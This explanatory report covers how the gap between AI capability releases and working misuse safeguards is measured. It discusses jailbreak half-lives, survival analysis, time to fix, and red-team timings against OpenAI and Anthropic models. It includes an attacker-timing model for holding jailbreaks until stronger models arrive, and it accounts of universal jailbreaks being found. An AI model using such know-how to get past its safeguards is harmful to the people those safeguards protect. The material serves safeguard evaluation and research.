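# Measuring the lag between AI capability releases and working safeguards

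## What the lag is and which dates define it

The lag between artificial intelligence (AI) capability releases and working safeguards is the time from the day a developer gives some group of users a new or stronger ability to the day the developer's protections against misuse of that ability pass a stated test. The models concerned are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They now also write software, look for security flaws and help with laboratory biology. Much of what they can do is dual use. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help both the engineer who repairs it and a criminal who wants to get in.

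Developers respond with safeguards, meaning any measures that stop or detect misuse. These may be ready before the model is released or weeks after, and a safeguard that is running on release day can still break two days later. The cause is usually a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A model's history therefore includes several dates that could mark the start of the lag and several that could mark its end. The choice of dates can change both the length of the lag and whether it is positive or negative.

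### How a model reaches its users

Staff come first. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, describe companies using their newest models internally for weeks or months before any public release. OpenAI's GPT-4 spent about six months that way. For GPT-5 they can point only to three weeks of testing by outside evaluators, and they note that internal testing may have run longer. Some models never leave the building at all, a possibility that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats as a form of deployment in its own right. Staff may also have a "helpful-only" version, which answers every request. Anthropic confirmed in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability, that such a version existed during training. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's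 test results and safeguards.)

Restricted release often follows internal use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. On 7 April, 42 days later, the company announced it and gave it to a small set of partners for defensive security work only. Under general access, anyone with an account can use the model, which still runs on servers the developer controls. Restricted and general release can happen on the same day. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched a single underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5, for everyone, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, with some of those safeguards lifted. A release date therefore means little unless it specifies who got access.

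The last route is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, and anyone can download and run them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, writes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that cheap techniques strip out trained refusals, users can switch off any accompanying monitor, and the developer cannot patch copies it no longer hosts. Some of the lags for an open-weight model therefore have no end date.

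### The layers of protection

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible full set of defences for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Refusal training teaches the model to decline some requests. Classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems, check the user's requests and the model's answers, and block either if it looks harmful. Account enforcement works more slowly. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in serious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the police. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name.

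With vetted access, the developer opens a model's strongest abilities only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked, instead of trying to pick out the bad users among millions. Developers can also combine the two approaches. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk.

Clymer and colleagues add two measures to maintain the other safeguards: a bounty for people who report jailbreaks, and retraining of the model and classifiers on those reports, which their hypothetical company does every 24 hours. The UK institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* calls such measures "maintenance safeguards", alongside system safeguards (which block harmful behaviour) and access safeguards (which keep people out). Maintenance safeguards matter here because their performance is measured as a length of time.

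The layers also have separate dates and fail separately. A developer can ship refusal training at launch and add a classifier a month later. A jailbreak that works on the bare model may fail against the product. OpenAI ran the main jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the model without its production classifiers, and noted that the results measured only one layer.

### What starts the clock and what stops it

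The earliest usable start date for the lag is the day an evaluation first shows the ability. This date is sometimes public because large developers publish policies with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced its conclusion, reached the night before, that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, then unreleased. The lag could also be measured from the start of internal use or from release to any stated group.

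For a particular jailbreak, the lag can also start later, on the day somebody finds it or the day the developer hears of it. The developer may never hear of a jailbreak found by a criminal, and even well-meaning finders can struggle to report one. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release, and has found that developers listen but dispute severity and set their own timetable for repairs. The date of a report may therefore be recorded only in private emails.

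The lag can be counted as ending when the developer deploys a fix or when an outsider verifies it. The first date relies on the developer's claim that the fix works. After researchers at Amazon got past some of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also reported that a US government testing centre had tried both the old and the new safeguards. Withdrawing access stops the count too, faster than any repair, but it shuts out every legitimate user and leaves the weakness unfixed.

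From these events come four quantities that people easily confuse:

- Time to jailbreak is the effort or calendar time that testers need to find a jailbreak of a stated standard. It measures how hard the safeguards are to beat.
- Jailbreak half-life is the time after which half of a set of known jailbreaks no longer work. It measures how fast old weaknesses disappear, whether or not anyone set out to fix them.
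- Time to fix runs from the developer learning of a jailbreak or of misuse to a fix that demonstrably works. It measures response.
- The interval from a capability evaluation to a matching safeguard measures readiness, and needs no jailbreak at all.

A developer can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, safeguards that withstand weeks of expert attacks might still take months to repair once someone bypasses them.

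### One invented model, twelve intervals

Suppose a developer builds a model called Heron. The dates below are invented and all fall in the same non-leap year. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which experts act as attackers. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a wide range of prohibited requests.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Staff begin to use Heron |
| 2 February | An evaluation shows that Heron can find serious software flaws unaided |
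| 2 March | Forty vetted partners get access, with refusal training only |
| 23 March | A new classifier passes its test: no universal jailbreak in 500 hours of outside red-teaming |
| 6 April | General release with the classifier running; 20 known narrow jailbreaks work on this day |
| 16 April | A researcher who started on 13 April finds a universal jailbreak after 30 hours of work |
| 20 April | The researcher reports it to the developer |
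| 22 April | The developer suspends general access |
| 27 April | The developer deploys a fix and restores access |
| 11 May | Outside testers confirm that the fix works |
| 8 June | Ten of the 20 narrow jailbreaks no longer work |
| 5 October | Another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, cheap to run |

| Interval | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use to matching safeguard | 12 January | 23 March | 70 days |
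| Capability evaluation to matching safeguard | 2 February | 23 March | 49 days |
| Restricted release to matching safeguard | 2 March | 23 March | 21 days |
| General release to matching safeguard | 6 April | 23 March | −14 days |
| Time to jailbreak, by calendar | 6 April | 16 April | 10 days |
| Time to jailbreak, by effort | 13 April | 16 April | 30 hours |
| Jailbreak found to jailbreak reported | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |
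| Jailbreak found to access withdrawn | 16 April | 22 April | 6 days |
| Time to fix, counted to deployment | 20 April | 27 April | 7 days |
| Report to outside verification | 20 April | 11 May | 21 days |
| Jailbreak half-life | 6 April | 8 June | 63 days |
| Adaptation buffer | 2 February | 5 October | 245 days |

The top four rows describe the same classifier passing the same test on the same day. A launch announcement would naturally use −14, since the protection came two weeks before the public did. For the forty partners it came three weeks late. The interval from the evaluation can turn negative as well. Had the developer adapted an older classifier, and had it passed the 500-hour test on an early version of Heron on 23 January, the result would be −10 days instead of 49. (It would have to pass on Heron itself. The UK institute has found that a more capable model can be easier to attack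 if its defences do not improve with it.)

The two versions of time to jailbreak differ because this researcher was not trying during the first week after release. Calendar time depends on both the strength of the safeguard and the number of people attacking it, while effort is closer to a measure of strength alone. The figure of 7 days for the fix is right only because the fix held when testers checked it on 11 May. If they had broken through again, the count of days from 20 April would have continued. In the half-life calculation, ten jailbreaks have no end date. Statisticians call such incomplete records censored, and analyzing them requires special methods.

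The bottom row uses the UK institute's term for the time between when defenders learn of an ability and when malicious users can use it in practice. The length of this buffer depends on the safeguards holding. If a criminal had found the universal jailbreak on 16 April and sold it cheaply, Heron's buffer would have shrunk from 245 days to 73.

Astra's lag is positive when measured from evaluation and negative when measured from release. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about the model's hacking ability on 6 August 2026. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating, disclosed that it had delayed parts of development and release to strengthen and test protections, and judged the safeguards sufficient. It announced the release on 3 September in its *Safety overview* (2026). If the developer's own judgement counts as the stop event, the lag is about 26 days from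 evaluation and −2 days from release. Meanwhile, OpenAI had been working on Astra internally, under controls it was still tightening in August.

Software security has long had negative intervals, in which the fix comes before public disclosure of the flaw. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traces the histories of 312 flaws, of which 268 (86%) were fixed before disclosure and 19 (6%) after it. Measured from disclosure, most software vendors appear early, but these figures don't show how long a vendor had known of the flaw or whether an attacker had known of it longer.

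### Why "working" needs a stated test

A useful definition of a "working" safeguard needs a numerical threshold somewhere between switched on and unbreakable. Most lags would end on release day if a safeguard only had to be switched on. The UK institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so no lag would ever end if safeguards had to be unbreakable.

Developers and testers have used several kinds of test. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bounty in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which is a weaker statement than finding none. Results from these tests can't be converted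 into one another, and a safeguard can pass one test while showing weakness on another. For example, the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief testing window, at about the same time that bounty participants were failing to find one.

The term "universal jailbreak" also needs a definition. Clymer and colleagues require an automatic or trivially easy method that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as an unrestricted version would. Anthropic separates universal jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unblock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from minor ones, which unblock only requests that were probably harmless. Its draft severity scale runs from 0 to 4 and scores a technique partly by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall without any repair, because other tools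 have become as capable.

Ideally the test would measure expected harm, using attackers' effort only to estimate it. Clymer and colleagues sketch a method in which a red team records how many harmful requests it can get answered for each hour spent evading safeguards. A model of attackers' patience then converts those results into expected harm, which must stay below a set threshold. The calculation also assumes that the developer can correct a rising risk within a month, a figure they call an arbitrary stand-in, so a measured time to fix could replace it when judging whether the safeguard works. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that red-teaming can quantify how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, but relating this to overall risk needs more research. For now, the tests in use mostly measure effort, in hours or dollars.

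The UK institute advises developers to state the requirement first, including which attackers they have in mind, then gather evidence, partly from third parties, and keep reassessing after release. This order matters whatever the unit, because a developer that picks its test after seeing the results can choose when to declare the lag over.

A classifier that blocks everything would pass a test of blocking alone, so the test also has to measure how often harmless requests are refused. OpenAI reports both for Astra's biology safeguards. On the most severe requests, the rate of safe responses rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for Astra, while wrongful refusals of benign requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a weaker model, and explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a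 more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. An update on 7 August, 59 days after launch, cut these diversions by about 85%. Judged by misuse alone, the biology safeguard was in place at launch. But someone asking Fable 5 to explain a blood test could not rely on getting an answer from it until August, and professional biologists were still waiting then because the classifier continued to divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

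## How to estimate a half-life from incomplete records

Ten of Heron's twenty known jailbreaks had no end date, and real collections are also missing some end dates. A study can end, a tester can lose access or a developer can retire a model while some of the jailbreaks still work. Medical researchers have long had the same problem when a trial closes before some patients have died. Their methods, known together as survival analysis, work for any wait that may continue after observation ends.

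### Survival, hazard and half-life

A jailbreak's lifetime starts on the day it is first known to work. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a jailbreak still works t days later. It starts at 1 and falls. The half-life is the median lifetime, the time at which S(t) reaches one half. The hazard rate on a given day is the fraction of the surviving jailbreaks that stop working that day.

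If the hazard is constant, survival follows the exponential curve S(t) = 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life. Half the jailbreaks are left after h days and a quarter after 2h. The hazard is ln 2 / h, or about 0.693/h. With Heron's half-life of 63 days, the hazard is about 1.1% a day, and five of the twenty jailbreaks would be left on day 126.

If the hazard is constant, one number describes the whole curve, but that may be a poor assumption here. When a jailbreak spreads on social media, the chance that it stops working is probably concentrated in the first week. When nobody has noticed it, that chance may stay low until the next model comes out and then rise sharply.

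### Ten jailbreaks, four without an end date

Suppose a researcher follows ten jailbreaks. The developer fixes six of them, on days 5, 12, 20, 45, 90 and 150. The other four still worked when the researcher last tested them, on days 30, 120, 200 and 200. These four records are called right-censored because each jailbreak's lifetime ends somewhere to the right of its last test on a timeline.

The obvious shortcut is to drop the four and take the median of the six known lifetimes, which is 32.5 days. Counting the last tests as if they were fixes gives 67.5 days, which is also too short. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958, uses the incomplete records for as long as they last. At each fix, the researcher divides the number of jailbreaks fixed that day by the number still under observation just before, and subtracts the result from 1. Multiplying these fractions together gives the survival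 estimate:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all fix days up to t

where dᵢ is the number fixed on a given day and nᵢ the number under observation.

| Day | Event | Under observation just before | Fraction surviving | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fix | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 12 | Fix | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 20 | Fix | 8 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 30 | Last test, still working | 7 | – | 0.70 |
| 45 | Fix | 6 | 5/6 | 0.58 |
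| 90 | Fix | 5 | 4/5 | 0.47 |
| 120 | Last test, still working | 4 | – | 0.47 |
| 150 | Fix | 3 | 2/3 | 0.31 |
| 200 | Last test of two, both working | 2 | – | 0.31 |

The curve first drops below one half on day 90, so the estimated half-life is 90 days, nearly three times the shortcut's answer. Keeping only the six complete records removes mostly long lifetimes, because slow fixes are the most likely to come after the study ends. The Kaplan–Meier calculation counts the jailbreak last tested on day 30 as a survivor on days 5, 12 and 20, then removes it from the group without counting it as fixed. The two jailbreaks that lasted 200 days count as survivors throughout, which keeps the curve higher.

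With only ten records, a standard 95% confidence interval for this median starts at 20 days and has no upper limit. We can't calculate the mean lifetime from the curve either, because it stops at 0.31 and the remaining lifetimes are unknown. Assuming a constant hazard avoids this problem. Six fixes in a total of 872 days of observation give a hazard of 0.69% a day and a half-life of about 101 days.

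Fix dates are usually vague as well. If the researcher retests every 30 days, a fix made on day 45 shows up on day 60, and the researcher knows only that it happened between days 30 and 60, which is called interval censoring. The fixes on days 5, 12 and 20 would all show up on day 30. Recording the retest date as the fix date overstates each lifetime, by half the gap between tests on average, so a proper estimate lets each fix fall anywhere within its interval. If the gap is much longer than the half-life, no method helps. With retests every 90 days, ten jailbreaks with a half-life of 2 days and ten with a half-life of 10 days would almost certainly leave the same record, because all of them would be fixed by the first retest.

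The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that records break off for reasons unrelated to how long the jailbreak would have lasted. This can easily be false. If the developer banned the tester's account on day 30 for using the jailbreak, it had probably noticed the technique, and a fix may have been days away.

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) applied Kaplan–Meier to jailbreaks but counted attempts instead of days. It therefore measures how many attempts a jailbreak takes and does not estimate half-lives. Topol sent 60 harmful requests to each of three small open-weight models, repeating each request until the model complied or had received it ten times. Another model judged the answers; on a separate test set, it had disagreed with human labels in 17% of cases. The share of requests that had not produced a jailbreak after ten attempts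 was 93% for Qwen3, 90% for Llama 3.2 and 48% for Phi-3 Mini.

Topol's summary figures nevertheless give Phi-3 Mini and Llama the same median of two attempts. Llama resisted 54 of its 60 requests to the end, so two can only be the median of the six that succeeded. Phi-3 Mini's survival curve reaches the halfway point somewhere between the sixth and tenth attempts. The paper evidently makes the 32.5-day mistake even though it has the right method a few lines away.

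### What software security measured

Software security researchers have been estimating lifetimes like these for years. Their most relevant data concern zero-days, which are flaws with no public fix. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained the records of a private group they call BUSBY, which found zero-days and wrote exploits, or code that takes advantage of them. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit "died" when someone else publicly disclosed a flaw it relied on.

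Of the 127 exploits suitable for survival analysis, 63 had died and 64 were censored. The Kaplan–Meier median was 5.07 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.71 to 7.55. A quarter died within about a year and a half, and a quarter were expected to last more than nine and a half years. Leaving out the censored exploits would have put the median in the second year, because 36 of the 63 deaths came within two years of discovery, 26 of them in the first year.

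Ablon and Bogart's survival curve also stopped short of zero, so they fitted an exponential model to get a mean. A hazard of 0.145 a year gave a life expectancy of 6.90 years and implies a half-life of 4.8 years, close to the Kaplan–Meier figure. The fit is worst in the first year, when 21% of the exploits died but a constant hazard of 0.145 predicts about 13.5%.

Ablon and Bogart's survival estimate excludes two groups of exploits that didn't fit the scheme. Thirteen were "immortal", because the vendor had stopped maintaining the product and would never issue a fix. Another 21 had stopped working on current versions after the vendor rewrote the code for other reasons, apparently without knowing about the flaw. Both groups have close counterparts among jailbreaks. An open-weight model's jailbreaks can be immortal in the copies people have already downloaded, and a hosted model's jailbreaks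 may stop working as a side effect of training the model's successor. A study of jailbreak half-life should include jailbreaks that stop working by accident.

Once a flaw is public and a patch exists, researchers can measure how quickly the patch spreads. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) followed 1,593 flaws in ten common Windows programs across 8.4 million computers. The median time to patch half of the vulnerable machines was 45 days, compared with 18 days for security analysts' machines. When exploits appeared, the median share of machines already patched was at most 14%. Whole organisations can take longer. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, a survival analysis of nearly 300 organisations, found a median of 100 days, with a quarter of flaws open for more than a year.

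Tenable's industry analysis, *What is the lifespan of a vulnerability*, leaves out flaws that organisations never fixed, on the grounds that they "can skew the overall results", but excluding them biases the results towards short lifetimes. Even with that exclusion, about 54% of the flaws in the analysis were still open after 120 days.

The median for closed cases can also hold steady while a growing share of cases stays open. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The data cover flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack. The median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days, but the share still open 28 days after listing rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and 9% had no foreseeable closure. Abbasi blames volume, which grew nearly eightfold in four years,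 though Qualys sells tools for coping with volume.

IT Brew's *By the numbers* cites another median from the Verizon report, 43 days to patch a flaw on the same government list, up from 32. In Abbasi's data, organisations had closed well over half of the cases by day 28, so the two figures must measure different things, perhaps whole flaws in one and individual machines in the other. A half-life for jailbreaks would be just as hard to interpret if readers didn't know what was counted and from what date.

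### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Nappa and colleagues' 45-day figure measures how quickly one flaw disappears from many machines. The developer of a hosted model can change it for every user in an afternoon, so no unpatched copies remain. A jailbreak half-life instead measures how quickly many different jailbreaks stop working on one model, so the patching figures are a poor guide for estimating it. BUSBY's collection of separate flaws is a closer match, though those flaws were spread across 64 vendors.

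When a jailbreak works on several developers' models, some fixes can again take much longer than the rest. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The median gap between the two patches was 11 days and the longest was 118, which gave attackers time to study the first patch and attack the other program. Someone who finds a jailbreak may not be free to warn the second developer. Gleave points out that the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes don't clearly permit it.

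Jailbreaks also differ from software flaws, which sit in a particular piece of code, because they can be reworded. Gleave cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all from combinations of simple public techniques. Some defences, however, can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Suppose ten entries in a study are rewordings of one technique and the developer blocks them all on the same day. The survival table would show ten deaths, but the researcher has observed only one, so the confidence interval will be far too narrow. If the developer instead blocks a single wording, the table will show a death even though the technique still works. Researchers have to decide whether to count wordings or techniques, and the half-life of techniques will usually be longer.

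Chance also affects the retests, because the same request can fail once and succeed the next time, as in Topol's experiment. If a jailbreak works on one try in ten, a single retest will wrongly record it as dead 90% of the time, and ten tries will still miss it 35% of the time. Some of these apparent deaths will reverse at the next retest. A jailbreak that really was dead could also return after a model update, just as a patched computer becomes vulnerable again when its owner installs an old version of a program. The simple Kaplan–Meier table doesn't account for either kind of reversal, because it allows each jailbreak only one death.

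### When it pays an attacker to wait

This section has so far considered only jailbreaks that appear in someone's records, but an attacker who finds a good one may prefer to keep it secret. The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple model in which the attacker can use the jailbreak now or save it for a more capable AI model.

Waiting has a cost, because the jailbreak may stop working. With a constant hazard, the chance that it still works after d months is 2^(−d/h). Waiting also has a benefit, because a better model can do more for a criminal. The essay gives a working jailbreak a value of 1 + d/T, where T is the time in which AI capability doubles. A jailbreak that brings in $100 today would bring in $200 after one doubling time and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting d months is the product:

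U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/T)

The best delay is where the slope of this function is zero. Differentiating gives:

U′(d) = 2^(−d/h) × [1/T − (ln 2/h) × (1 + d/T)]

The factor in front is never zero, so the bracket must be zero. That requires 1 + d/T = h/(T ln 2), so d = h/ln 2 − T. If d is negative, the attacker should already have acted, so the best delay is the larger of 0 and h/ln 2 − T.

At the start, waiting adds value at a rate of 1/T a month and loses it at a rate of ln 2/h, so waiting is worthwhile only if h is greater than T ln 2. The essay takes T = 4.3 months from METR, an evaluation group that tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete. The threshold for h is therefore about 3 months.

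| Half-life h | Best delay | Expected value, with immediate use = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 months | under a day | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 1.90 |
| 60 months | 82.3 months | 7.78 |

The essay concludes that attackers may rationally hold a jailbreak for months or years. The right-hand column, which follows from the same formula, weakens the case for the shorter delays. With a half-life of six months, an attacker who waits the ideal 4.4 months gains 22% on average but has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. A criminal who needs money soon might reasonably decide not to wait. The incentive to wait is strong only when half-lives are long, such as the roughly five years that Ablon and Bogart found for zero-days.

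For the ten invented jailbreaks, the attacker's best timing depends heavily on the estimate of h. The Kaplan–Meier half-life of 90 days is just below the threshold, so the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. With the exponential estimate of 101 days, which is just above the threshold, the attacker should wait about two weeks. Across the confidence interval for h, the best choice ranges from immediate use to waiting for years.

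Several of the model's assumptions affect the answer. The essay notes that value may level off as capability rises, which would favour earlier use, or grow faster than linearly. Suppose value doubles with every doubling of capability. Then U(d) becomes 2^(d/T − d/h), and no intermediate delay is best. The attacker does best to use the jailbreak immediately if h is below 4.3 months and to hold it indefinitely if h is above. Faster growth in value therefore raises the threshold for h, but makes waiting far more attractive above it.

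The assumption of a constant hazard is doubtful because a jailbreak is most likely to fail when the next model arrives, with new training and perhaps new classifiers. A smooth half-life misses that jump in risk. The jump also matters to an attacker who is saving a jailbreak for the next model. If that model would double the jailbreak's value, waiting is worthwhile only if the jailbreak has a better than even chance of carrying over.

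The model also leaves out the attacker's other reasons for impatience, such as the risk of arrest or of a rival reaching the victims first. If these risks halve the attacker's prospects every six months, and the jailbreak's own half-life is six months, the combined half-life is three months and the attacker has almost no reason to wait.

Finally, the attacker in the model uses the jailbreak only once. The essay argues that saving a jailbreak is worthwhile because using it makes it easier to discover and patch. But an attacker who can use it quietly a few times, or who faces a careless developer, doesn't have to choose between using it now and using it later. The essay concedes that some new AI models are still vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. Its case that strategic hoarding happens at all relies mainly on an analogy with governments and companies that stockpile zero-days. The essay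 calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do the same with jailbreaks, which seems a fair guess, but it documents no actual stockpile.

### How hidden jailbreaks bias the public record

Even a little hoarding would distort the measurements. Kaplan–Meier can use a censored jailbreak because its minimum lifetime is known, but it can't correct for hidden jailbreaks that never enter the data. If attackers had hidden four jailbreaks that still worked on day 200, adding them to the ten in the worked example would give fourteen records. The survival curve would then end at 0.54, so the half-life would move from 90 days to beyond the end of the study.

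Unreported jailbreaks probably last longer than published ones, because developers fix the ones they hear about. Retests of published jailbreaks will therefore tend to underestimate the half-life of unreported ones. This is a problem for the attacker-timing model, where h is the half-life of an unused, secret jailbreak, which can't be measured from public data.

Other public measures tend to make safeguards look better than they are. The time to jailbreak recorded in a bounty or red-team exercise will be longer if the people with the best techniques stay away. Gleave suggests that some capable testers may already be staying away because they object to the confidentiality terms. Average times to fix include only reported cases, and misuse reports include only jailbreaks that someone has used and someone else has noticed. Misuse reports may describe current harm fairly well, since an unused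 jailbreak hurts nobody, but they may still be a bad basis for predicting what happens when a stronger model arrives.

If attackers do save jailbreaks for better models, the hidden ones should surface soon after major releases. Safeguards would then seem to have weakened suddenly, even if the new model's were as strong as the old one's. But a cluster of jailbreaks after a release is weak evidence of hoarding, because honest testers also rush to try a new model. A technique that appears after a release and also works on the previous model would be stronger evidence. It would show that the weakness existed before the release, though not that anyone knew of it.

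Software security researchers got better data only because a private group shared its records, and those records were also incomplete. BUSBY's data left out an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations. Other groups may have known about some of the exploits classed as "living" and also kept them secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that Ablon and Bogart's study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of secrecy worry more about how often an adversary finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. The study's rate of public rediscovery, about 5.8% of a stockpile in a year, is only a proxy for that. To measure the bias for jailbreaks, researchers would need a similar private collection with discovery dates, and would have to retest it on every new model.

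## How long expert testers need to find a jailbreak

A jailbreak's half-life is measured from when someone finds it, so it excludes the time spent searching. Testers measure that time separately, usually in hours of expert effort. In Heron's case, the search took 30 hours. Real results range from a jailbreak found in ten minutes to more than a thousand hours of searching without success. Differences in safeguards account for part of that range, and differences in the testers' goals, methods and access account for much of the rest.

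### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute timed attacks on two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert posed as an attacker who wanted help with biological misuse. The expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

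Both jailbreaks were universal and made the model comply at a high rate with harmful requests it would normally refuse, though the institute gives no figure for that rate. For a wider set of timings, it describes a stricter standard, under which the prohibited information a jailbreak extracts must be roughly as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. The institute also warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because an answer can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

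Only one timing has been published for each system, so nobody can tell how much of the fortyfold difference was luck. The expert who took 10 minutes barely had to search, because they already knew a jailbreak to try. If the developer had patched that jailbreak the day before, breaking the same system might have taken hours.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of the institute's team, gives further timings.

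| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The second and third rows show that the choice of category or developer can matter nearly as much as six months of progress. A report that tracked only the best-defended developer's biology safeguards would show rapid improvement, while one that tracked fraud or harassment might show almost none. Davies attributes the gains more to companies' investment, mainly in classifiers and extra training, than to smarter models. Companies have focused most of that effort on a narrow set of requests. The institute says that even for those requests, coverage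 is incomplete, and models answer some malicious ones without a jailbreak.

Access to a model's weights also matters. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, which puts them roughly level with closed models from less careful developers.

Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric", and one reason is that the testers keep getting better. Each time defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. Seven hours of work by an expert with two years' practice and a library of old jailbreaks is a tougher test than seven hours by the same person when they started.

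### The 2026 tests of OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, reports that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the same figure in its account of the institute's evaluation. The jailbreak drew prohibited content in response to every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

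Six hours is much longer than the roughly 10 minutes Davies reported for requests outside biology. That suggests OpenAI's cyber safeguards had reached roughly the level of the best biology safeguards of 2025. The comparison is loose, because Davies didn't say which categories the 10 minutes covered.

OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute tested the safeguards in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks while OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. The testers had grey-box access, meaning they could see some of the safeguards' inner workings that are hidden from ordinary users. They could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block an answer, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in.

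The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for software flaws and developed exploits, and they appeared to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak by launch. The institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

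The institute's experts, helped by grey-box access, apparently did better in a few hours than automated testing did in 700,000 chip-hours. A large amount of computing time is therefore weak evidence about how long a skilled person would need. Automated testing may still be a good way to find weaknesses that people would miss.

Four private red-teaming firms also tested GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June. They too saw the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. An attack passed their initial test for a universal jailbreak if it produced prohibited output on multiple examples. OpenAI then tried the attack on longer hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all the firms' findings before launch, but does not say how many there were or how many hours the firms spent finding them.

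For GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, OpenAI reports that four private firms, again with grey-box access, found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. OpenAI first assessed whether a jailbreak unlocked more of what its policies forbid, then whether the model was worse at developing exploits while jailbroken. These criteria are harder to meet than a test that only requires prohibited output on a few examples, so they may be part of the reason no jailbreak qualified, along with better safeguards.

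OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. The company's red-teamers could see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which made jailbreaks easier to find. One measured part of this work used an estimated 200,000 chip-hours, excluding the attacking models' own computing. The card's account of red-teaming includes no safeguard test by the UK institute, so it has no Astra figure to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

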